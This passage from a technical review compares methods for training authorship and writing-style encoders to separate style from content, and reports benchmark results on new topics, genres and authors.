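| Whole collection | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.24 |

Matching by conversation could have taught the encoder to treat a shared topic as evidence of different authors. All of the negatives but only about a quarter of the positives share the anchor's conversation, so $\Delta_{\text{topic}}$ is negative. Agarwal and colleagues' reordering model learned to penalize shared topics under similar conditions. Wegmann and colleagues argue that CISR did not, because its AUROC hardly changes between the two test sets. An encoder with a negative $\beta$ should do worse on random pairs, where a person's own posts share a topic much more often than strangers' posts do.

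Clustering about 15,000 posts by their CISR vectors produced groups that shared small formal habits. In one cluster, 97 per cent of the posts had no final punctuation mark, and another had posts with curly apostrophes instead of straight ones. But controlling for conversation doesn't remove all differences in content. If one person in a conversation mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", an encoder can tell them apart without using style. The method also needs conversation labels, which most writing doesn't have.

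Kulumba and colleagues matched negatives by academic field instead. They built HALvest-Contrastive from HAL, a French open-access repository of research papers. The positive passage comes from a different paper by exactly the same authors, and the negative passage comes from a paper in the same field that shares no author with the anchor. The label is the set of authors because the records don't show who wrote which passage. About 51 per cent of the examples have a single author.

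As a check, they compared this strict version with a looser one, in which the positive could also come from the anchor's own paper. They used BM25, a search formula that scores texts by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. On four-sentence passages, BM25 ranked the positive above the negative 79.3 per cent of the time in the looser version and 68.4 per cent in the strict one. On eight-sentence passages, the figures were 89.1 and 78.2 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so shared vocabulary still helps reveal the author in the strict version. $\Delta_{\text{topic}}$ is smaller than before but still positive, because a field such as computer science is much broader than one scholar's interests.

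Both versions take their negatives from the anchor's field, so comparing them also isolates the effect of harder positives, which was small. On the strict four-sentence test, a RoBERTa encoder trained on the strict examples chose correctly 88.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.0 per cent for one trained on the looser examples. At the other lengths the gain was between 0.9 and 1.7 points. Some texts counted as wrong may also be by the right person writing with other co-authors, since between 11 and 12 per cent of the wrong texts that one of the encoders ranked second to twentieth shared an author with the query.

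Language is an even easier cue than topic. Kim, Zhang and Jurgens (2025), in *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation*, trained the encoder MSR on 4.5 million authors in 36 languages. In a batch of mixed languages, most negatives for a Georgian text would be in other languages, and the encoder could rule them out by language alone. They therefore filled each batch with texts in one language. The share of searches that placed the right author in the top eight rose from 49.8 to 56.0 per cent for languages in the training data and from 32.8 to 39.2 per cent for other languages. On the kinds of English text used in training, the share fell slightly, from 20.5 to 19.9 per cent.

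### Generating texts that differ only in style

Two replies in one conversation can still say very different things. Patel and colleagues control the content more closely by having GPT-4 write the texts. They chose 40 style features, such as the active voice, contractions, long words, emojis and a formal tone, and prompted the model for 100 pairs of sentences per feature. The two sentences in a pair mean the same thing, but one has the feature and the other has less of it or none. To keep the sentences varied, the prompts took topics from random web pages and specified the length, tense, grammatical person and sentence type. Human judges agreed with the labels 92 per cent of the time.

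The anchor and the positive both have the style feature but come from different sentence pairs, so they match in style and differ in subject. The negative lacks the feature and is a paraphrase of the anchor in half of the examples and of the positive in the other half. In one example, the anchor and the positive are both in the active voice, but the anchor is about adoring a piece of designer leatherwork and the positive is about observing the effect of rising temperatures on tropical diseases. The negative is the anchor rewritten in the passive. The anchor is closer to the negative in topic and vocabulary, so the encoder can succeed only by recognizing the voice. About 320,000 such triplets come from at most 4,000 sentence pairs.

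An encoder trained this way may learn only the listed features. Patel and colleagues tested this by removing features from the training data. They first removed the ones that appear in their version of STEL-or-Content, which left 34, and then also removed every related feature, which left 25.

| Style feature in the test | Trained on all 40 | Trained on 34 | Trained on 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or informal | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
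| Complex or simple | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Contractions | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Emojis | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

RoBERTa without this training averages 0.05, so the encoder kept 65 per cent of its gain with 34 features and 50 per cent with 25. Results differ greatly between broad and narrow features. The encoder still captures formality fairly well, probably because it can infer it from long words, polite phrasing and other features that remain in training, but it no longer captures contractions at all. A writer's unusual habits are more like contractions than like formality, and no list of 40 features can cover them all. Patel and colleagues therefore also trained a version in which half of the triplets are CISR's natural ones. This mixed encoder, which they call StyleDistance, averages 0.29.

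CISR scores 0.22 on this test, compared with 0.42 in its own paper. The encoder is essentially the same, but the scores are averaged differently. Formality and complexity, on which CISR does best, make up 1,630 of the 1,830 items in the original test. Patel and colleagues add emoji use as a feature and weight all five features equally.

In *mStyleDistance*, Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Russian. They dropped features that a language lacks, such as articles in Chinese. Native speakers rated sentences that GPT-4 wrote directly in each language above machine translations of its English sentences, except in Hindi and Japanese. In half of the triplets, the positive and negative are in a different language from the anchor, so the encoder cannot match words. Qiu and colleagues also repeated the removal tests. The encoder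 kept 75 per cent of its gain within a language when the tested features were left out of training, and 89 per cent when the tested languages were left out.

It is less clear how much of the benefit depends on paraphrases. In *Challenging Assumptions in Learning Generic Text Style Embeddings*, Ostheimer, Kloft and Fellenz (2025) tried contrastive training on small style changes without paraphrases. They grouped sentences by the kind of edit, such as a change of tense or some added information, and trained BERT and RoBERTa to bring sentences of the same group together. A simple classifier used the resulting vectors to tell styles apart in five collections, including one of Shakespeare and modern English and one of eight Bible versions. Across two encoders, five collections and three ways of sampling the sentences, purely contrastive training lowered accuracy in 29 of 30 comparisons. Ostheimer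 and colleagues suggest the lack of paraphrases as one cause. Other possible causes are the very small batches, with 16 sentences in two styles, and the choice of edits, many of which have little to do with the styles in the test.

### Hiding content words

Researchers can also keep the same pairs and change what the encoder reads. While training MSR, Kim and colleagues hid a random 20 per cent of the content tokens, with a new selection at each step. They chose that rate after trying different rates on a tenth of the data. Identifying content words normally requires a stop-word list or a grammatical tagger, and many of the 36 languages have no reliable one, so the team treated the most frequent tokens in the training data as function words and the rest as content.

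To test the idea, they trained RoBERTa on English texts with different kinds of masking. The table gives the share of searches that ranked the right author in the top eight.

| Masking in training | Kinds of text seen in training | New kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 14.6% |
| Random 20 per cent of content tokens | 24.7% | 16.2% |
| All proper nouns | 19.1% | 13.0% |
| Everything except stop words | 10.3% | 7.9% |

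Both fixed masks did worse than no masking, even though they remove more of the topic. Kim and colleagues attribute this to training the encoders on texts with systematic gaps and then testing them on complete ones. The random mask leaves each word visible most of the time, so the encoder can still learn that someone prefers a certain adjective. But Kim and colleagues did not try random versions of the fixed masks, and the low score for stop words alone may also mean that content words carry much of what identifies an author.

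It is also unclear why the random mask works. Its relative gain was almost the same on familiar kinds of text (9 per cent) as on new ones (11 per cent). If the mask worked mainly by weakening the topic cue, the gain should be clearly larger on new kinds, where familiar topics help less. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra variety in the training data, since each text appears with different gaps each time. A mask that hid 20 per cent of all tokens, including frequent ones, would help to separate these explanations, but none of the four versions does this. The method adds little computation because it needs no extra model, and the encoder reads complete texts after training.

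### Using a model of meaning

General-purpose semantic encoders place texts on the same subject close together, so they offer a ready-made measure of content. Huertas-Tato, Girón-Jiménez and colleagues (2024), in *Isolating authorship from content with semantic embeddings and contrastive learning*, put their vectors into the loss itself. A batch has two texts by each of $N$ authors. The encoder under training, which starts as STAR, gives the style vectors $S_i$ and $S'_i$ for author $i$. A frozen semantic model gives the vectors $C_i$ and $C'_i$ for the same two texts. The loss for author $i$ is InfoNCE with all the semantic vectors as additional negatives:

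$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(S_i,S'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(e^{\cos(S_i,S'_j)/\tau}+e^{\cos(S_i,C_j)/\tau}+e^{\cos(S_i,C'_j)/\tau}\right)}$$

With $N=2{,}048$, each anchor has 2,047 ordinary negatives and 4,096 semantic negatives. The semantic negatives include the anchor's own semantic vector, so training pushes a text's style vector away from the representation of its meaning.

Huertas-Tato and colleagues compared this method with further training STAR on the same data using plain InfoNCE. On blogs, accuracy in identifying the author was 39.3 per cent with plain InfoNCE and 44.7 per cent with the new loss. On fan fiction the overall difference was small (77.4 and 79.2 per cent), but it was larger among authors who write about many fictional worlds, rising from 46.4 to 53.4 per cent for the 1,000 most varied authors. Topic is the worst guide to identifying these writers, so the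 result supports the method. The blog results support it less strongly, because the share of mistakes that confused two bloggers in the same category fell only from 11.9 to 10.3 per cent.

They also tested the encoders on PAN, a long-running series of shared tasks on authorship. STAR scored 62 per cent before any further training. Training on fan fiction raised this to 63 per cent with the semantic negatives and lowered it to 57 per cent without them. Training on blogs lowered it to 59 per cent with the semantic negatives and 58 per cent without them.

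The extra terms do not force topic out of the style vectors. A search for an author depends only on the style vectors' similarities to one another, which stay the same if all the style vectors rotate together. Their similarities to the semantic vectors do change, so an encoder could satisfy the new terms by moving its vectors to a region that the semantic vectors do not occupy and continuing to encode topic there. The gains suggest that training did something more useful, but the loss does not guarantee it. The method also assumes that the semantic vectors contain no trace of style, which Huertas-Tato and colleagues themselves call "obviously untrue".

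Man, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, use separate encoders for style and content. They first train the style encoder, which is built on a large language model, with the supervised contrastive loss on 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors. For each anchor, they use BM25 to find the most similar documents by other people and add these as hard negatives.

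In the second stage a content encoder joins the style encoder. From a document $d$, each produces the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution, and the system draws a style vector $z_s$ from one and a content vector $z_c$ from the other. A language model, the generator, then has to rebuild the document from the two vectors. This is a variational autoencoder, with the loss

$$-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(d\mid z_s,z_c)\bigr]+\lambda_s\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z_s\mid d)\,\Vert\,p(z_s)\bigr)+\lambda_c\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z_c\mid d)\,\Vert\,p(z_c)\bigr).$$

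The first term is large when the generator reconstructs the document poorly. Each KL term measures how far a vector's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, so it penalizes the information the vector holds.

The generator must also judge whether one person wrote two texts, given their style vectors, and whether the texts share a subject, given their content vectors. It must explain its answer in each case. For this task, Man and colleagues collected 132,000 pairs of texts, either by one author on different topics or by different authors on similar topics. The language model QwQ-32B wrote the explanations that the generator learns to reproduce.

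They tested simpler versions on a collection of reviews, news articles, tutorials and forum posts, in which many authors wrote in more than one genre.

| Version | Right author in the top eight |
|---|---|
| First stage only | 52.7% |
| Second stage with one encoder for both style and content | 58.3% |
| Two encoders, no judgements about pairs | 66.0% |
| Two encoders, a small classifier judges the pairs | 65.4% |
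| Two encoders, the generator judges and explains | 72.2% |

Separate encoders made a large difference. Adding a small classifier trained on same-or-different labels for the hard pairs did not improve on the version without judgements. Scores rose further only when the generator also had to give reasons. Those reasons may not be the real ones, because QwQ-32B was given the right answer before it wrote each explanation. All five versions also use the BM25 negatives, so the table does not show how much those contribute. The method needs the most compute of the contrastive ones, because it uses a large encoder, a second encoder, a generator and a 32-billion-parameter model to write the explanations.

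Man and colleagues describe the two vectors as independent, on the basis of this equation:

$$q(z_s,z_c\mid d)=q(z_s\mid d)\,q(z_c\mid d)$$

The equation only means that, for a given document, the random variation in one vector is independent of the random variation in the other. Both encoders read the whole document, so both vectors can still record that it is about chess. The KL terms discourage this somewhat, because they penalize information twice if both vectors store it, but nothing rules it out.

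### Rebuilding a text from its paraphrase

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) introduce LUSR in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*. They define style as whatever a paraphrase changes, and train an encoder to supply the information needed to undo the change. LUSR is not contrastive, and its loss uses no positives, negatives or author labels.

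Take a human text $t$ and a machine paraphrase of it, $P(t)$. The style encoder, which starts as RoBERTa-large, turns $t$ into a vector $e_s$. A frozen semantic encoder from the SBERT family turns $t$ into a vector $e_l$. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, then receives the input

$$X=\bigl[\,W_s e_s\,;\;W_l e_l\,;\;E(P(t))\,\bigr]$$

and has to produce the original text. Here $E(P(t))$ is the sequence of token vectors for the paraphrase, the semicolons join the parts into one sequence, and $W_s$ and $W_l$ are learned matrices that bring the two vectors to the size that Llama expects. The loss is the usual one for a language model,

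$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_k\log p(t_k\mid t_{<k},X),$$

where $t_k$ is the $k$-th token of the original and $t_{<k}$ are the tokens before it. Training adjusts the style encoder, the two matrices and a set of small matrices added to Llama. It leaves the semantic encoder alone.

Suppose someone writes "cant make it tonite, sorry!!" and the paraphrase reads "I am unable to attend this evening. I apologise." The paraphrase and the semantic vector give Llama the meaning of the message but not the missing apostrophe, the spelling of "tonite" or the two exclamation marks, so the style vector can lower the loss by supplying them. A single vector has little room to encode a post of up to 128 tokens word for word, so it should capture general habits more than exact wording.

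Rivera Soto and colleagues tested the effect of freezing the semantic encoder by letting it train with the rest of the model, then using the style vectors for few-shot detection. The partial AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.91 with five examples and from 0.69 to 0.66 with one. With five examples, the detector therefore misses about 18 per cent of machine texts instead of 8. A likely reason for the drop is that a trainable semantic encoder can also learn to represent spelling and punctuation, which leaves less for the style encoder to learn. The choice of paraphraser mattered somewhat less. With five examples, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B both gave 0.96, and Ministral-8B gave 0.93.

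These tests measured detection, not how much content the style vector holds. Freezing the semantic encoder does not keep content out, because the style encoder can lower the loss by recording anything the other inputs lack. For example, if a paraphrase drops a name or number that SBERT represents poorly, the style vector can store it. Rivera Soto and colleagues acknowledge that SBERT's biases about meaning carry over into what LUSR treats as style. LUSR scores 0.25 on STEL-or-Content, about the same as CISR's 0.24 in the same comparison.

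The method can use any human text, but a language model has to paraphrase all of it first. Rivera Soto and colleagues generated five paraphrases for each of about a million Reddit posts. They used account names to choose a varied sample of 63,184 people with 16 posts each, but the training itself used no author labels.

### Can style and content be separated?

For most writers, style is not fully separate from content, although all these methods assume that it can be measured separately. Wegmann and colleagues point out that people may write more formally about their careers than about their hobbies. Suppose that 90 per cent of posts in a legal forum are formal, compared with 30 per cent in a gaming forum of the same size. A formal post from one of these forums then has a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent, of coming from the legal forum. A vector that records formality therefore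 also reveals something about topic, and removing all information about topic would mean removing formality.

Training on pairs matched by topic rests on a more defensible assumption than using a model with two independent vectors. Two people in the same legal forum can differ in formality, and an encoder can use that difference to tell them apart when topic doesn't help. The encoder may still represent topic to some extent, as long as topic does not decide the comparison. CISR and HALvest-Contrastive take this approach, though their stand-ins for topic are crude.

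Word choice is the hardest case because it reflects both topic and style. Corpus linguists deal with this by asking whether the writer had an alternative. Wang describes a study in which Mollin (2009) looked for word combinations peculiar to Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, in a corpus of three million words. Most of the combinations that looked personal belonged to the register, so Mollin kept those that Blair preferred over available synonyms. By this criterion, always writing "automobile" where others write "car" is style, but the training methods would treat it in quite different ways.

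| Method | Likely treatment of the habit |
|---|---|
| CISR, HALvest-Contrastive | Learns it if other people in the same conversation or field write "car" |
| StyleDistance | Has no example of it, except through features such as long words or a formal tone |
| MSR | Learns it, but with the word hidden in about a fifth of cases |
| Semantic negatives | Probably keeps it, as a semantic model gives the two words similar vectors |
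| Separate style and content encoders | Needs the word to rebuild the text, and either encoder can supply it |
| LUSR | Learns it if the paraphraser changes the word to "car", and has no reason to if the paraphraser leaves it in place |

The boundary between style and content thus depends on the paraphraser's vocabulary in LUSR and on word frequency in MSR. Both come close to Mollin's criterion in many ordinary cases, though neither is a theory of style.

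The test results are consistent with partial separation. On the five-feature version of STEL-or-Content, no encoder averages above 0.31, so all of them usually place a paraphrase in the wrong style closer than a different sentence in the right one. The test is hard because the wrong answer shares most of its words with the anchor. Wegmann and colleagues note that some items are also unfair. Their construction guarantees only that one sentence in each pair is, for example, more formal than the other, so the sentence labeled as the mismatch can be closer to the anchor in style. Scores on formality are higher, at 0.72 for StyleDistance and 0.70 for CISR.

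Removing topic also removes evidence about who wrote a text. On random pairs of Reddit posts, the encoder trained without any control for topic reached an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.71 for the one trained with same-conversation negatives. Someone trying to link two accounts that discuss the same rare hobby would lose accuracy by ignoring the hobby. But topic doesn't help an investigator compare a threatening letter with a suspect's business e-mails, and a topic-driven encoder could point to the wrong person.

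## Performance on new topics, genres and authors

Researchers use the term "cross-domain" for very different tests of authorship encoders. Some tests only add authors who were absent from the training data. Others change the topic, genre or language, and many change several of these at once. Difficulty also depends on whether the change is between the training and test texts or between the two texts being compared. An encoder trained on Reddit comments can be tested on pairs of Amazon reviews, where the genre is new but the same for both texts. Matching a review with a news report by the same person is harder, because a person's writing changes with the genre.

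The early tests of LUAR were among the easier ones. In 2021 Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues trained separate encoders on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction and tested each on all three. The Reddit encoder transferred well. The fan-fiction encoder did poorly on the other two collections, which Wang and colleagues attributed to its small and topically narrow training set. Fincke and Boschee (2024) recount in *Separating Style from Substance* that adding Reddit comments to the training data raised the mean reciprocal rank by 4.5 per cent on Amazon and 12.4 per cent on fan fiction, while adding Amazon reviews or fan fiction to other data did not help. These tests changed authors, topics and genre together, so they cannot show which of these changes an encoder can handle.

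### New authors

A contrastive encoder can handle new authors because it learns to compare texts rather than choose from a fixed list of names. It does this better when trained on more authors. Wang and colleagues trained LUAR's architecture on about 100,000, 1 million and 5 million Reddit accounts and tested each encoder on later comments. Mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.482 to 0.592 to 0.682. Some of the gain may come from the longer period covered, since the smallest collection spans a single month and the largest nearly five years.

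Published scores on new authors range from almost perfect to very low. In the 2021 PAN shared task, the best system verified the authorship of fan fiction by new authors, set in new fictional worlds, with an AUROC of 0.99. Wang notes in a survey that this measures transfer only within one website and one genre. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 50 systems on a much more varied collection of 428,150 texts in ten languages and 66 genres. The best system ranked a text by the right author in the top five of 21,808 candidates for 25.8 per cent of searches. More than half of the texts have at most 100 tokens, and the average author has fewer than three texts, so a search often has only one right answer.

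The same benchmark gives an AUROC of up to 0.968 for verification, which is compatible with the first result. At 0.968, a text by someone else outscores a text by the right author 3.2 per cent of the time, so among 21,808 candidates an average of about 700 wrong texts would rank ahead of the right one. The figure also overstates how well the systems tell authors apart, because Huang and colleagues score every pair in a pool that spans ten languages. Judging from the share of each language, about 87 per cent of random pairs are in two different languages, and an encoder can reject those by language alone. If all the errors fell on the remaining 13 per cent, the AUROC within a language would be about 0.76.

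The style of known authors also changes over time. Wang describes a study of six nineteenth-century French novelists in which a conventional classifier's average confidence that two works had the same author fell from 0.95 for works published within a year of each other to 0.81 for works fifteen years apart. For German reviews, the F1 score for verification fell from 0.90 within a year to 0.69 after nine to ten years.

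### New topics

Wang and colleagues ran three experiments in 2023 to find out what LUAR's vectors encode. In the first, they hid content words during training. One version hid only nouns, and another hid nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which together make up nearly half of all tokens. They then tested the encoders on complete texts from Reddit, Amazon and fan fiction.

Hiding nouns hardly changed the scores, and the harsher mask lowered them only modestly. The fan-fiction encoder even improved on all three collections when nouns were hidden, and hiding only proper nouns helped about as much. About 35 per cent of the nouns in fan fiction are proper nouns, compared with 22 per cent on Reddit and 20 per cent on Amazon, and a character's name identifies the fictional world more than the writer.

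Other researchers, including Kim and colleagues with their fixed masks, had less success with masking. When Fincke and Boschee replaced each content word with its part of speech, the share of searches that ranked the right author in the top eight fell from 57.0 to 45.9 per cent. Masking seems to help mainly when the training texts cover few subjects, as fan fiction does. Even the favourable results show only that an encoder can learn to recognise authors without content words, not that an encoder trained on complete texts ignores them.

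The second experiment addresses that more directly. Wang and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase the query texts, which kept most of the meaning but changed the wording, and left the texts to be searched unchanged. They compared LUAR with plain SBERT, the sentence encoder it is built on. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank.

| Collection | Encoder | Original queries | Paraphrased queries |
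|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | LUAR | 0.325 | 0.139 |
| Fan fiction | SBERT | 0.203 | 0.167 |
| Reddit | LUAR | 0.263 | 0.026 |
| Reddit | SBERT | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Amazon | LUAR | 0.266 | 0.025 |
| Amazon | SBERT | 0.165 | 0.069 |

When the text was paraphrased, LUAR lost about 90 per cent of its score on Reddit and Amazon. On Amazon it scored well below SBERT, so it had relied little on the subject matter that a paraphrase preserves. On fan fiction it kept 43 per cent, which fits the idea that character names and plots help it there. Poor paraphrases could have caused the drop by losing the meaning, so Wang and colleagues discarded the half of each query whose paraphrases strayed furthest from the original. Among the rest, how closely a paraphrase matched the original's meaning had almost no relation to how far the right author fell in the ranking.

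In the third experiment, Wang and colleagues tested LUAR, the Reddit-trained encoder, on tasks it had not been trained for. SBERT was better at telling whether two groups of financial news stories shared a topic. LUAR was better at telling whether two groups of texts shared a broad style, such as Shakespeare, song lyrics, tweets or the Bible. But LUAR got worse at recognizing these broad styles as the number of accounts it was trained on rose from 100,000 to 1 million to 5 million, even though it got better at finding authors. Wang and colleagues suggest that with more authors the encoder learns finer distinctions between individuals, and that these cut across broad categories.

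### STEL and STEL-or-Content

Wegmann and Nguyen's STEL test measures whether an encoder can match sentences by style when content gives no help. For example, the encoder might be given two sentences with the same meaning, one formal ("The train was delayed by an hour, and no explanation was offered") and one informal ("train was an hour late lol, nobody told us why"). It then has to match them with two sentences on another subject, "The restaurant does not accept reservations" and "they dont do bookings btw". The right answer pairs formal with formal and informal with informal. Both possible pairings match a sentence about trains with one about restaurants, so the encoder can't use topic to choose between them.

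STEL-or-Content, described in the previous section, tests whether a model matches sentences by style rather than content. With the same sentences, the anchor could be "train was an hour late lol, nobody told us why", and the two candidates would be "they dont do bookings btw" and the formal sentence about the delayed train. The informal sentence about bookings is correct because it matches the anchor's style.

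With the simplified model of the previous section, in which similarity is $\alpha$ times the likeness in style plus $\beta$ times the likeness in topic, an encoder passes a STEL item whenever $\alpha$ is above zero. For STEL-or-Content, let $x$ be the sentence that matches the anchor $a$ in style and $y$ the one that matches it in content. The encoder succeeds only if

$$\alpha\,\bigl[\mathrm{style}(a,x)-\mathrm{style}(a,y)\bigr]>\beta\,\bigl[\mathrm{topic}(a,y)-\mathrm{topic}(a,x)\bigr].$$

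The bracket on the right is at its maximum because $y$ is a paraphrase of the anchor, so an encoder can be sensitive to style and still fail nearly every item.

LUAR does this. In the paper that introduced LUSR, Rivera Soto and colleagues compared five encoders on both tests and on authorship verification, where they averaged scores over the PAN tasks of 2013, 2014, 2015, 2020 and 2021. All scores are out of 100, and guessing gives 50 in every column.

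| Encoder | STEL-or-Content | STEL | PAN verification (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | 30 | 85 | 73 |
| LUSR | 25 | 84 | 74 |
| CISR | 24 | 78 | 70 |
| MSR | 6 | 82 | 73 |
| LUAR | 5 | 82 | 78 |

LUAR is the best encoder at verifying authors but the worst at ignoring content. One reason is that attention to topic improves scores on the PAN data. Wang reports that in PAN's fan-fiction tasks, texts by the same author are more alike in topic than texts by different authors. In another study described in the survey, a model given only content words reached an AUROC of 0.95 on PAN data sampled to control for topic. LUAR's five-point lead over StyleDistance may therefore come partly from subject matter.

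LUAR's score of 5 on STEL-or-Content is consistent with the paraphrase experiment. In that experiment, the correct match was a different text by the same author, which shares at most a general subject with the query. In STEL-or-Content, the wrong answer repeats the anchor's content almost word for word, which rarely happens in authorship searches. The test also uses single sentences, which Wang and colleagues consider too short to show a writer's style.

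### New genres

A change of genre seems to reduce attribution accuracy more than a change of topic. Wang describes a corpus in which 21 undergraduates each wrote in six genres on six topics. A classifier attributed 94 per cent of texts correctly when trained on the other five topics, and 82 per cent when trained on the other five genres. Corpora with several genres by the same author are rare because people use different names on different sites.

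In *CROSSNEWS*, Ma, Le and colleagues (2025) linked journalists' articles to their posts on Twitter, now X. For training, they linked 2,260 journalists by automatic name matching, and a manual check put the accuracy of the links at 93.6 per cent. For testing, they manually identified the accounts of 500 journalists at the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the *Times of India*, and collected 100 articles and 100 tweets from each. They joined short tweets together until each sample had at least 500 characters.

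They also introduced SELMA, a method that needs no training on authors. It uses a general-purpose embedding model, built on the language model Mistral-7B, that accepts an instruction before the text. SELMA embeds one text with an instruction describing the authorship task and the other without it, then compares the two vectors by cosine similarity. The table shows how accurately each system decides whether two texts have the same author, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Ma and colleagues trained the first two systems on the same kind of text pairs as in the test.

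| System | Two articles | Two tweet samples | An article and tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier over short sequences of characters and words | 69.5% | 69.4% | 55.8% |
| LUAR | 73.7% | 72.9% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3 70B, prompted with a list of stylistic cues | 73.7% | 82.0% | 64.0% |
| SELMA | 85.8% | 66.1% | 78.5% |

The classifier barely beats guessing across genres because it relies on features specific to one genre. Its strongest features were hash signs, at signs and exclamation marks for tweets, and words such as "said" and "trump" for articles. LUAR scores 67.8 per cent after training on pairs that mix the two genres, but only 59.8 per cent after training on pairs of articles.

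Identifying one journalist out of 500 is much harder. With 30 known articles per person, SELMA identified the author of another article 56.9 per cent of the time and the author of a tweet sample 18.4 per cent of the time. LUAR managed 28.3 and 7.5 per cent. Random guessing would be right 0.2 per cent of the time, so both models can still identify some authors when the genre changes.

It is less clear that SELMA relies on style. Its embedding model learned to match texts by meaning, and 97.6 per cent of the journalists in the test write mainly on one topic, so a sports reporter's tweets can be linked to the same reporter's articles by subject. When Ma and colleagues repeated the article test with 75 journalists who all covered global politics, SELMA's accuracy was 52.2 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for 75 random journalists. LUAR was more accurate on the single-topic group, at 43.1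 per cent compared with 38.5 per cent for the random group. Part of SELMA's lead therefore seems to come from topic. The instruction raised verification accuracy on mixed pairs from 64.3 to 78.5 per cent but made little difference to attribution. Verification needs a similarity threshold, which Ma and colleagues set on other journalists' texts, so the instruction may work partly by making the scores fit that threshold better.

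CISR's training method, which the benchmark lists as STEL, stayed at about 50 per cent on every kind of pair after retraining on the journalists. The retrained model labelled nearly every pair as the work of different authors, and its F1 scores varied widely between runs. The training seems to have failed, so the result is poor evidence against controlling for topic.

Fincke and Boschee trained for cross-genre matching without examples of one person writing in two genres, since each author in their training data wrote in only one. To approximate the problem, they paired each author's two documents that were furthest apart according to SBERT, and dropped the author if even those two were too similar. They then filled each batch with authors whose documents lay close together, to make the negatives hard. Because an author's two documents were far apart by design, they grouped authors by only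 one of the two. After every pass through the data, they regrouped the authors using the encoder's latest vectors, so each new pass concentrated on authors the encoder still had trouble separating.

The test collection was made for a US intelligence research programme. It covers five genres, including board-game reviews and news stories, and the same people wrote in more than one. The table shows the share of searches in which the right author ranked in the top eight, after training on eight sources.

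| Same-author pairs in training | Batches | Authors | Same genre | Different genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 413,169 | 57.0% | 22.5% |
| Random | Similar authors together | 413,169 | 71.3% | 31.1% |
| Most distant, similarity at most 0.4 | Similar authors together | 311,563 | 69.8% | 35.4% |
| Most distant, similarity at most 0.2 | Similar authors together | 201,673 | 66.4% | 36.7% |
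| Most distant, similarity at most 0.1 | Similar authors together | 129,725 | 64.9% | 37.5% |

Hard negatives improved accuracy by a wide margin both across genres and within a genre. Hard positives raised accuracy by about six points across genres and lowered it by about as much within a genre. The strictest setting gave the best cross-genre result with less than a third of the authors. The loss within a genre comes from training on an author's least similar documents, which teaches the encoder to discount resemblances that are useful when the genre stays the same. Having fewer authors does not explain the loss, since a limit of 0.9 keeps 97 per cent of them and still gave only 65.0 per cent.

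The experiments also suggest why earlier attempts to add genres had disappointing results. With random batches, training on all eight sources instead of Reddit alone barely changed the cross-genre score, from 22.3 to 22.5 per cent. With hard negatives and hard positives, adding the other sources raised the cross-genre score from 34.1 to 36.7 per cent and the same-genre score from 59.3 to 66.4 per cent. In a random batch drawn from eight sources, as in STAR's balanced batches, most negatives come from a different source than the anchor and are easy to reject.

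### STEB and its two scores

Research groups had each chosen their own tests, so Rivera Soto and colleagues built STEB to compare 40 models under one protocol. Its five kinds of task are pair verification, clustering, retrieval, order alignment and probing. Order alignment extends STEL to longer sequences of styles, and one version adds a distractor text on the same topic but in an unrelated style. Probing tests whether a simple classifier can predict features such as the number of adjectives from a text's vector.

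STEB gives two overall scores. The operational score is based on the tests researchers have built, most of which concern authorship. It groups datasets on which models rank similarly, so that near-duplicates do not count several times, and then averages over the tasks, counting two forms of pair classification separately. The definitional score is based on a definition of style. It averages how well a model recognizes the styles of people, genres, registers, periods, dialects and demographic groups, how sensitive it is to linguistic features, and how independent it is of content, which the distractor tasks measure. The table gives both scores out of 100, with one component of each.

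| Model | Operational score | Retrieval of authors | Definitional score | Content independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR (CRUD version) | 50.8 | 77.6 | 43.6 | 10.6 |
| STAR | 50.8 | 67.0 | 44.9 | 14.1 |
| StyleDistance | 49.3 | 49.6 | 56.1 | 44.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 48.7 | 63.2 | 45.8 | 18.7 |
| MSR | 48.1 | 63.5 | 42.7 | 12.4 |
| CISR | 45.6 | 45.9 | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| E5-large-v2 | 41.8 | 49.9 | 38.0 | 5.2 |
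| GPT-2 XL | 35.6 | 28.8 | 41.0 | 29.1 |

No model is best on every measure. LUAR is far ahead in retrieval, STAR in clustering and StyleDistance in order alignment, and the three nearly tie on the operational score. STAR is also the best at recognising kinds of style beyond the individual author, perhaps because it was trained on books and blogs as well as social media. StyleDistance's lead on the definitional score depends on content independence, which makes up a third of that score.

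A model can score high on content independence and still be a poor encoder. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with no training on style, scores nearly three times as high as LUAR on this measure but is poor at finding authors. Models that rely on content score below chance on the test items, so a model whose vectors contain little information about either style or content can score higher by coming closer to chance.

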